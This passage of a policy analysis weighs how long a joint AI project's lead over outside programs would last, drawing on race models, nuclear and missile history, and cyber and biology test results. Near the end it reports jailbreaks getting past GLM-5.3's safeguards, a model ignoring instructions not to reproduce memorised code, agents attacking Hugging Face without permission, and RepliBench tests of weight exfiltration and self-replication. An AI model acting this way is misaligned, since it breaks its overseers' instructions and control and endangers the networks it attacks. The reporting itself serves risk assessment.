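Extra time for safety may also be most useful near the end. Gan assumes that, at full speed, the second half of the capability scale takes only the last three months but accounts for three-quarters of the risk. The AI Futures Project objects to fixed compute shares because most of the delay they cause comes early, when systems are less dangerous and less able to help with safety research. It recommends aggressive pacing from about the point where AI automates all coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start sooner.

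A project with a short lead has reason to save most of it for the late stage of development. But it would then depend heavily on knowing how far behind the outside program is, at a time when a month-old estimate could be badly out of date.

The path is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's example, so the model doesn't independently support either figure. IFP points out that AI research could become fully automated without progress being faster than it is today. The capability gap would then grow much less, and timing errors would do about the same harm at any stage.

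### Thefts, breakthroughs and idle chips

A stolen model could erase a lead overnight. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal the trained parameters of American models, and that companies can't currently prevent it. A model that can automate AI research would be an especially attractive target because the thief could use it to build the next model.

The AI Futures Project uses the threat of theft as an argument for pacing. If a company races to build a very powerful model before it can protect one, China may have the same model soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could produce a larger lead at the stage where it matters most. A secure data centre isn't especially expensive by the standards of frontier AI. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a large one, and $37 million to $50 million for a prototype. But a joint project between several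 countries might be harder to protect than a company, since spies could target the member state with the weakest security.

An outsider that steals a model still needs enough chips to use it fully. By Gan's equations, an outsider with a sixteenth of the project's compute would take about 37 months to complete the path without copying. If it stole the halfway model in month 15, it would finish in about month 25. A state with a thousandth of the project's compute would take about 71 months on its own, or about 48 with the same theft. The theft saves this state more time than it saves the larger outsider, but the state still finishes two and a half years behind a project that kept going at full speed.

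An outsider could also find a better training method on its own. Suppose it needs 12 months to catch up with a halted project, and after four months it discovers a method that doubles its speed. It would do the remaining eight months of work in four, and catch up after eight months instead of 12. ChinaTalk's argument about experiments suggests that such a discovery is more likely in a laboratory with plenty of compute. But a project that has stopped experimenting gives up part of that advantage, and may not learn of the outsider's discovery until the outsider's next model appears.

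Chips also keep accumulating during a slowdown. If the outsider's supply grows faster than expected, *q* rises and the lead runs out sooner. Parrack considers two such risks, that export controls might fail and that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. A joint project would be less exposed to the second risk, because pooling compute is one of its purposes.

Chips that the project leaves idle during a pause can also make its later progress dangerously fast. In Gan's model, the second half of the path normally takes about three months. If the project stops at the halfway point for a year while its compute keeps doubling every six months, it can complete the second half in about a month and a half after it resumes. This would help it stay ahead but take it through the most dangerous stage twice as fast. The AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder".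 A project can avoid some of the danger by buying fewer chips or by continuing to limit the share it uses for research after the pause, but either choice makes it easier for the outsider to overtake.

### If only the outsider automates its research

If a joint project refused to use automated AI research because it judged it too dangerous, an outsider that did use it could overtake the project from some distance behind. Gan doesn't model this case, but a small change to the equations gives a rough estimate. If the project never uses research tools better than those it had at the start of the path, while its compute keeps growing, it needs about 30 months to reach the end instead of 18.

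An outsider that follows the original path seven months later overtakes the project in about month 23 and finishes in month 25, when the project has reached only 0.69. The project would need a lead of about 12 months to finish first while abstaining throughout. Twelve months is the bottom of the range Anthropic wants by 2028, and longer than almost any current estimate of the lead over China.

This comparison favors the outsider because it assumes the outsider has as much compute at each stage as the project had. As Parrack argues, chips matter more when AI systems do the research, because a program with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. An outsider with a sixteenth of the project's compute would need about 37 months even with automation, so a project that abstained from automation would still finish first if both started at the same point. But if copying made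 the outsider's compute four times as effective, the outsider would need only 27 months and would finish three months before the project. A state with a thousandth of the compute would finish more than three years after the abstaining project, unless it stole a model or learned much of what it needed from others.

Abstaining could therefore be feasible against a mid-sized or sanctioned state but not against China. Agentic coding, the skill that Chinese firms copy most, also makes automation easier for them. ChinaTalk reports that one company's effort to copy it accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026.

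A project facing a close outsider could still abstain from automating its research at first and keep automation ready as a fallback. With a seven-month lead, it could wait until month 22 in this example, when the outsider is halfway along the path. If it then automated at full speed, it would finish in less than two months, about a month before the outsider, because it would have more than twice as much compute. If it waited until month 24, they would finish at about the same time. The project would have to notice the outsider's progress and decide within those two months. It would also have to hurry through the stage it had been trying to approach slowly.

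## How a distant program comes to look close

The joint project's members will have only an estimate of how long their lead is, though all the calculations about using up a lead assume they know its length. A program that is years behind can still hurry them if they think it may be months behind. The usual word for this, misperception, covers three problems that need different remedies.

Officials may hold a *false belief* that the outsider is about level, although their evidence shows it is two years behind. They may face *honest uncertainty* because the outsider hides its work and nobody can tell whether it is one year behind or three. In that case, worrying about the one-year possibility isn't a mistake. Or they may be hearing *exaggeration* from someone who would gain from a race, such as a company that wants lighter regulation or an air force that wants more missiles. Better reporting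 can correct a false belief, but it does little to resolve uncertainty about a well-hidden program, and people who gain from alarm will often find new grounds for it.

### Pressure from uncertainty alone

Suppose the project needs a six-month lead to finish its safety work, and its analysts estimate that the outsider is 12 months behind. If the estimate were exact, the project would have six months to spare. But suppose the true lag follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the estimate. With a standard deviation of four months, the true lag is within four months of the estimate about two-thirds of the time, and there is a 7 percent chance that it is under six months. With a standard deviation of eight months, that chance is 23 percent.

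| Estimated lag | Chance that the true lag is under 6 months (standard deviation 4) | Same chance (standard deviation 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 40% | 45% |
| 12 months | 7% | 23% |
| 18 months | 0.1% | 7% |
| 26 months | almost 0% | 0.6% |

If a project's uncertainty about its rival's lag doubled from four months to eight, the estimated lag would have to rise from 12 months to 18 to keep the risk at 7 percent. The project would need six more months of lead to offset the extra uncertainty, so good intelligence can be as valuable as faster research.

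These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the standard deviation for any outside program. It is probably small for Chinese companies, which publish their models, and much larger for a secret state program. If analysts think a sanctioned state is 26 months behind, with a standard deviation of 13 months, there is a 6 percent chance that the lag is short enough to create race pressure. A well-observed program 12 months behind poses about the same risk.

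AI programs are also unusually hard to assess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that planes and missiles are easier to count, and that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Even people in the same government can read the evidence differently. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians model uncertainty differently, and that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. A joint project would have to satisfy several governments, so its most worried member might end up setting the pace.

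### The German bomb

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because its scientists feared that Germany would have one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Nobody could yet judge how close any country was to building one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) report in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940. The uncertainty was genuine, and it was plausible that Germany would get a bomb first.

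In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists continued with fairly small reactor experiments. The Americans didn't know this and expanded the Manhattan Project, their own bomb program, until it took up 0.4 percent of US GDP in 1944.

The US Army sent a scientific intelligence unit, the Alsos mission, into Europe close behind the advancing troops. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg, and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. In April 1945 the mission reached Haigerloch and dismantled an experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team had achieved one in Chicago in December 1942, so Germany was at least 28 months behind on that step.

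The news barely affected the American program. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, after he heard that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but he was the only scientist who resigned for that reason. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb on 16 July. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he and others kept worrying until the test was over. With Germany defeated, the project could have delayed the test for more checks without risking a German victory in the race. But the war with Japan gave it another reason to hurry, and it had already spent most of the money.

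Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. He may well be right that better information in 1939 would have delayed the start, but no spy could have supplied it, because the Germans themselves didn't yet know they would fail. Accurate information arrived in 1944, eight months before the test, and the American project didn't slow down.

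### The missile gap

The second case involved all three problems at once. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think Soviet leaders hoped the United States would see itself as hopelessly behind and stop competing. The US Air Force, which stood to receive most of the money for American missiles, was already privately predicting hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1959. Civilian analysts had little hard evidence against this, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind.

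| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, about 1957 | Hundreds of missiles as early as 1959 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number, 1961 | 4 |

American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and by the autumn of 1961 the new administration knew that the United States was ahead in missiles rather than behind. The United States had 40 missiles, and the Soviet Union had four.

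Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous arms race by revealing its true missile numbers. Their own figures cast some doubt on this, because they put American production at more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. If that is right, the United States had at most about 40 when it learned the truth and built at least 96 percent of the total afterward. The false belief about Soviet numbers helped start the program, but by 1961 factories, contracts and military plans depended on it. The administration also expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles eventually, which it did. Better information didn't persuade anyone to stop at 40, but it may have kept the program smaller, since some Air Force commanders wanted several thousand missiles.

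In both cases the leader had already committed itself to the program when it learned that it was far ahead, and it carried on. A joint project that hopes to slow down when it gets good news about a rival would probably have to decide beforehand what news would be good enough.

### What a leader does when it can't see its rival

Emery-Xu and colleagues also built a formal model of how knowledge about a rival affects safety. They start from Armstrong's race, in which each side's score is its capability minus the safety it chooses, and they add luck. The higher score no longer wins for certain. Instead,

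chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × difference in scores))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If one state scores 0.5 more than the other, it wins 73 percent of the time at *m* = 2 and more than 99 percent of the time at *m* = 10. Decisiveness tends to be low early in a field's history, when nobody knows what will work, and high when a new system improves on an existing one. Most new frontier models are improvements of that sort.

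Luck changes the effect of a known lead. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's equations, when both states know each other's capability and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. As in Armstrong's model, one unit of capability is the amount a state gives up to be completely safe.

| Decisiveness | Rivals level | Leader one unit ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
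| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |
| No luck | 100% | 0% |

When luck matters a lot, evenly matched rivals have little to gain from cutting corners and are fairly careful, but a distant follower sometimes wins. At *m* = 2 and *m* = 4, the leader in the right-hand column takes every precaution. All the remaining risk comes from the follower, which takes fewer precautions and wins 22 percent of the time. So some of the worry about a distant rival is justified even when everyone knows exactly how far behind it is.

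Uncertainty about a rival's capability can make a leader cut safety when the rival is no threat, even if nobody has lied to the leader and it has reasoned correctly. In the version of the model without luck, suppose that capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.5, with the leader at 1.35 and the follower at 0.15. If the leader knows only its own capability, the model's formula gives it a safety level of 0.675, half its capability, so the chance of disaster is about a third. If it also knew the follower's capability, it would choose complete safety.

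In Armstrong's model, a leader becomes less careful when it learns that a rival is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957 as a historical example. The Americans had underestimated the Soviet program and given their own a low priority. After the Soviet launch they hurried, and launched a satellite of their own within four months.

Averaged over all possible gaps, knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. In one simulation with high enmity, states that know each other's capability are safer than states that know only their own when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6, and less safe when it is above 6. Armstrong's warning that information can be dangerous therefore applies mainly to decisive races.

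The model also covers a race in which the loser's system, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each controls only part of the risk and so benefits less from its own care.

### Strengths that aren't capabilities

Some officials think a rival is close because they are measuring the wrong thing. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, made this argument about American views of China. People in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down had no clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough. She inferred from the policies they favoured that their answer was "the larger, the better".

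Qian thinks many Americans discount the benchmarks, which consistently show China behind, and look instead at resources or at how widely Chinese companies and consumers use AI. She examines several of these supposed advantages, including talent.

China trains many engineers, and a few prominent researchers have returned from the United States to run Chinese laboratories. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as their American competitors. Researchers who move to China also have fewer chips for their experiments.

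China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and cheap power can't replace missing chips. Qian also notes that China has less electricity per person, but this is a weaker reason to discount its electricity advantage than the chip shortage, because a data centre depends on spare capacity rather than the national average. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao Shunyu, a leading AI researcher at Tencent, counted electricity among China's strengths but said the main obstacles were chip production, especially lithography (the printing of circuits on silicon), and software.

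Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, and Chinese companies rarely share the data their own platforms collect. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that initial training on such text took 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 7 percent by late 2026. The share for later training, which needs specialised data, would rise from 5 to 55 percent.

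Qian's remaining examples concern adoption: sales, downloads of open models and the spread of AI through the economy. A country can do well at all of these with last year's models. She attributes much of the confusion to people who mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements and a few striking companies for the whole industry.

She is right that none of this would let China overtake during a pause of a year or so. Over ten years, talent and power stations could matter a great deal, particularly if China learned to make advanced chips. Adoption can also be an advantage for some purposes. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that a lead depends on the user and the task. Someone who needs to run a model on their own computers without the developer's permission may be better off with a Chinese one. This is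 a good objection to ranking countries by a single number, but such advantages don't make Chinese developers any more likely to automate AI research first.

The same confusion could make smaller outsiders look close. A Gulf state has money and electricity, India has engineers, and France has well-known researchers. Each could announce an impressive national plan and still be years behind in training frontier models.

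### The reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cost much less than comparable American ones. The release upended stock markets, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value in one day. Epoch never found a Chinese lag shorter than four months between 2023 and late 2025, so anyone who concluded that China had caught up was wrong. But investors were mostly asking whether AI companies would keep buying so many expensive chips, and they could worry about that without misjudging the lag.

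Kimi K3 caused a similar alarm when Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026. Within a day it led a ranking of models by how well they build the visible parts of websites. News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) quotes David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, as saying "This is how you lose the AI race". Sacks blamed obstacles to new data centres, state regulation and proposals to make developers seek approval for frontier models. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported on 20 July that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks".

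Other evidence was available almost immediately. Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. K3 scored 1,679 to Claude Fable 5's 1,631 in the website ranking, which is based on people's preferences between models' outputs. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

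On 23 July the American and British governments' testing institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). In one test, models had to turn known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 averaged 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the American models 28.5.

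K3 continued the existing trend in Chinese models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind and probably six, and noted that its provisional score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the Chinese trend line. People who saw its arrival as a sudden change in the race were mistaken, and they could easily have checked by extending that line, which would have led them to expect a model about this good.

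Chinese developers had been modest about their own position six months earlier. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20 percent. Zhipu AI's founder, Tang Jie, thought the gap might be widening. His admission is more credible because Zhipu had just raised money on the stock market, which gave him an obvious reason to claim the opposite. Yao was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up within the same period.

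The government's response to K3 is harder to classify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions on Chinese developers were possible, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Both were responding partly to the accusation that Chinese companies had copied American ones, which a correct estimate of the lag wouldn't resolve.

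Companies could still fear losing business to a rival even with good information about its progress. DW quotes the technology specialist Alvin Graylin, who argues that 98 percent of customers won't pay 10 to 20 times more for a slightly better model. If he is right, a Chinese developer six months behind can take a lot of business from an American one, and both companies know this. They therefore have a reason to hurry that a joint project without sales targets needn't have.

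### Who gains from the alarm

People drew different lessons from K3, mostly ones they already believed. Sacks blamed regulation, while Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Thorbecke, in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, concludes that America needs more open models and describes a letter from 179 start-ups and founders that used K3 to argue against a ban on foreign models.

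Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces a longer history of such arguments. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper ad saying America must win the "AI war". His company, Scale AI, sold data and services to AI developers and the military. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

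Rendall and colleagues think some of the speakers believe the story and others may be inflating the threat. They compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information about a foreign rival and a financial interest in competing with it. The Air Force of the 1950s fits that description well. But people with a financial interest can still be right, and people who favour pacing are tempted to describe the lead as longer and safer than it is. A joint project would do better to get its estimates from analysts whose budgets don't depend on the answer.

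### Programs that nobody can see

The best reply to Qian is that benchmarks cover only models that are available for testing. A government that intended to overtake the joint project would have a strong reason to hide its best system, and the project's members would be negligent to ignore this.

States have hidden weapons programs before. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think outsiders never realised how far it had got. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons program in closed cities that most maps didn't show. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress also makes it harder for close rivals to sustain restraint.

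But training a frontier model takes far more equipment than either of those programs needed, which limits how wrong an estimate can be. By the earlier formula, a state with a thousandth of the leader's compute is about 32 months behind before any copying, and each doubling of its compute cuts that lag by 3.25 months. To be only six months behind, it would need eight more doublings, or 256 times the compute analysts thought it had. That is about 280,000 H100 chips instead of 1,100, more than China had in October 2025. Intelligence agencies could overlook a few thousand smuggled chips, but they could hardly miss 280,000 and the power supply to run them.

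Caution about hidden compute is reasonable for China, however. If China had twice as many usable chips as analysts believed, the same rule would shorten its lag by about three months, which could use up half of a six-month safety margin.

A small state could also get close by stealing a model or finding a much cheaper training method. Counting chips gives no warning of either. The joint project would have to protect its own models and watch for signs of theft, but neither task requires it to develop AI faster.

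### What would remain with perfect information

Most of the race pressure from China would probably remain even if every member of the joint project knew exactly how far behind each outside program was. Officials would stop panicking at each new Chinese model, and the project would no longer need a reserve for measurement errors. But a rival seven months behind, or nine or ten counting hidden American models, is still close to any project that needs six months for safety work. The leader could lengthen that lag somewhat by making it harder for rivals to follow quickly.

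When a sanctioned state trains its own models and is two or more years behind, almost all the pressure to race comes from error, exaggeration or uncertainty about what the state is hiding. If the project had perfect information about the state's program, the only pressure left would come from the small chance of a theft or a breakthrough. A friendly mid-sized state that lets others test its models creates little uncertainty, so if its program seems to threaten the project's lead, someone has probably mistaken its ambitions for results.

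Learning that its rival is far behind can't remove the pressure on a leading country that doesn't know how large a lead it wants. In June 2026, a month before K3, Bessent described China as "trailing substantially". In clips that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played together, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose" the AI arms race to China. These statements are compatible, because a government can know that it is well ahead and still refuse to slow down if it treats any loss of its lead as the beginning of defeat.

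## When a program that stays behind still becomes dangerous

An outsider that is too far behind to overtake the joint project can still build dangerous systems, only later than the project could. If the frontier crosses a danger threshold at time *T*, a program with lag *L* crosses it at about

*T* + *L*.

Suppose the frontier crosses some threshold in January 2028. An outsider seven months behind crosses it in August 2028, and one 26 months behind crosses it in March 2030.

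*L* has to be the lag in the dangerous skill, not the average lag. A program that spends its whole budget on finding software flaws will be closer to the leader in that skill than its general test scores suggest. Published lags are measured between public releases, so *T* has to be the date of the leader's public release. The project's staff will usually have had the model for some weeks by then, which gives them slightly more warning.

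The relation assumes that somebody at the frontier crosses the threshold. If the joint project stops short of it, the outsider may still cross it, at a time that depends on its own rate of progress and how much it had been copying.

### Harms that a stronger rival doesn't prevent

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause: misuse by people, misalignment (systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and systemic effects such as mass unemployment. This helps to decide who is responsible, but a joint project also needs to know which harms its own lead can reduce. One way to find out is to ask whether a harm would shrink if the project's system improved while the outsider's stayed the same.

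The military advantage a state gets from an AI program mostly shrinks as the program falls further behind. Software that plans air operations helps less against an enemy with better software, so a state that is years behind gains little over the members, although it may still gain a lot over a weaker neighbour.

Biological weapons are different, because a pathogen is no less infectious when another country has better AI. The project's systems might help develop vaccines or detect an outbreak, but only if the members had already set up the laboratories and factories needed to put that ability to use. Loss of control is similar, because better AI elsewhere doesn't make the outsider any more careful, though it might help track down agents that have escaped from the outsider's computers.

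Cyberattacks fall in between. A large company can use the best models to find and repair its own flaws before an attacker with a weaker model finds them. A better model doesn't protect a small hospital running old software unless somebody uses the model to repair the hospital's network.

### How quickly open models followed in cyberattacks

Cyberattack is the danger with the best evidence, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has given closed and open-weight models the same tests. Some of these tests use a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

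In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both models were closed, so their developers could monitor users and refuse requests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the lag of the leading open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from the ranges, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open models would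 match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

If they did, and the lag held, April plus four to seven months would give a date between August and November 2026. One open-weight model finished the range sooner. NIST reported in July that Kimi K3 had completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, and Moonshot AI later published the model's weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, whereas the best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

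GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, came closer to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it too could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making open-weight models look risky, but other testers also found the model capable.

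| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32-step network attack | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| GLM-5.3 | Working attacks on software flaws (Anthropic) | 12% of attempts | 14% for Mythos |
| GLM-5.3 | Multi-stage attacks (Irregular, a security firm) | 3 of 13 scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, in a different set |
| GLM-5.3 | Planted flaws in web applications (A Security, a security firm) | 86% found per run | 86% for the best closed model tested |
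| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | The same planted flaws | 93% found per run | 86% for the best closed model tested |

The second and third rows come from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In other tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after the testers told it not to. That could make its coding scores misleading, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes those tests as separate from the attack scenarios.

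The last two rows look the most favorable to open models, but they also warrant the most caution. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, A Security compared the models in those rows with five from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The reported comparison included Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol but no Anthropic model, so it doesn't show that open models have caught up with the strongest closed ones.

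Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag also differ by method. The Straits Times reports that US government testers put it about four months behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates six to seven months using Epoch AI's cyber index.

One open-weight model has completed the same range as Mythos Preview, though much less reliably, and another has nearly matched it at building attacks. Both came out within about four months of Mythos Preview, much sooner than March 2027, when scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match its general ability. This is a good reason not to use the average lag to estimate the lag for a specific danger.

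The Decoder has suggested that the lag should be longer in cyberattacks than in general ability. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer that trains on Claude's answers gets few good examples of how to carry them out. This might explain why Kimi K3 did badly on the hardest attacks. It fits GLM-5.3 less well, since Epoch estimates that the model lags about as much in cybersecurity as in general ability.

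Attacks are easier on the ranges than they usually are. "The Last Ones" has a route deliberately built in for the attacker and no defenders. NIST concludes only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has directed it to and given it initial access. Many clinics, schools and local governments have networks of roughly that kind.

Meanwhile, frontier models can now take over a well-defended simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a research company with strong security and no deliberate route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing and building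 the range, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending this network. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them should be able to repeat the result by some time between April and July 2027, counting from AISI's announcement on 1 December.

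### What AI adds to biological weapons

In biology, models have shown more ability to answer questions than to help people do laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed the experts' baseline by up to 60 percent. They also do better than the experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to eight months behind in general, so by the *T* + *L* relation, one probably matched the experts on open-ended biology questions during 2025.

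Good answers from an AI model don't necessarily lead to success in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site tested this in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

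Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

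So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. We also can't infer much from it about the models of late 2026 or about people with laboratory experience. But the *T* + *L* relation still makes the trial relevant to outsiders, because open-weight models have probably reached the level of the closed models it tested. A small benefit to novices is therefore a reasonable first guess for what a person can get from a downloaded model today.

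Developers have been more cautious than the trial might suggest. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. Both companies described these measures as precautions, and neither claimed to have shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model's help.

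There is less evidence about open-weight models. CAISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. That result measures how often the model refuses to answer, not how competent its answers are. CAISI also points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, so the model's competence matters more than how often it refuses.

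OpenAI measured competence more directly in August 2025, before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss. It trained a version to be as helpful as possible with dangerous biology and found that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had judged to be below its danger threshold. A joint project could run the same test on each new open model.

The trial's emphasis on novices also affects which outsiders to worry about. A state that wants biological weapons can hire biologists, as the Soviet Union did, so it probably gains less from a chatbot than an individual does. An outside state's AI program may add more to the danger if its model is published or stolen than if the state uses the model in its own weapons program.

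### Escaping from human control

A system would need several abilities to keep running after its operators tried to stop it. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from AISI, measured whether models could obtain money and computing power, copy their own parameters out of a secure system, install themselves on new machines and keep running there for a long time. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at more than half of the tasks in 15 of 20 categories when given ten attempts at each task. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine categories.

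The models could rent computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving fast.

These tests measure the separate steps in controlled conditions. They don't show whether a model could complete the whole sequence while cloud companies and police were trying to stop it, how long its copies would survive, or whether it would attempt it without being told to. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face without permission, but breaking into a company is different from surviving independently on the internet.

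Publishing a model's weights makes one of the steps much easier. A closed model has to get its weights out of a guarded data centre, whereas a copy of an open-weight model can download them. It would still need to pay for computers and avoid the people looking for it.

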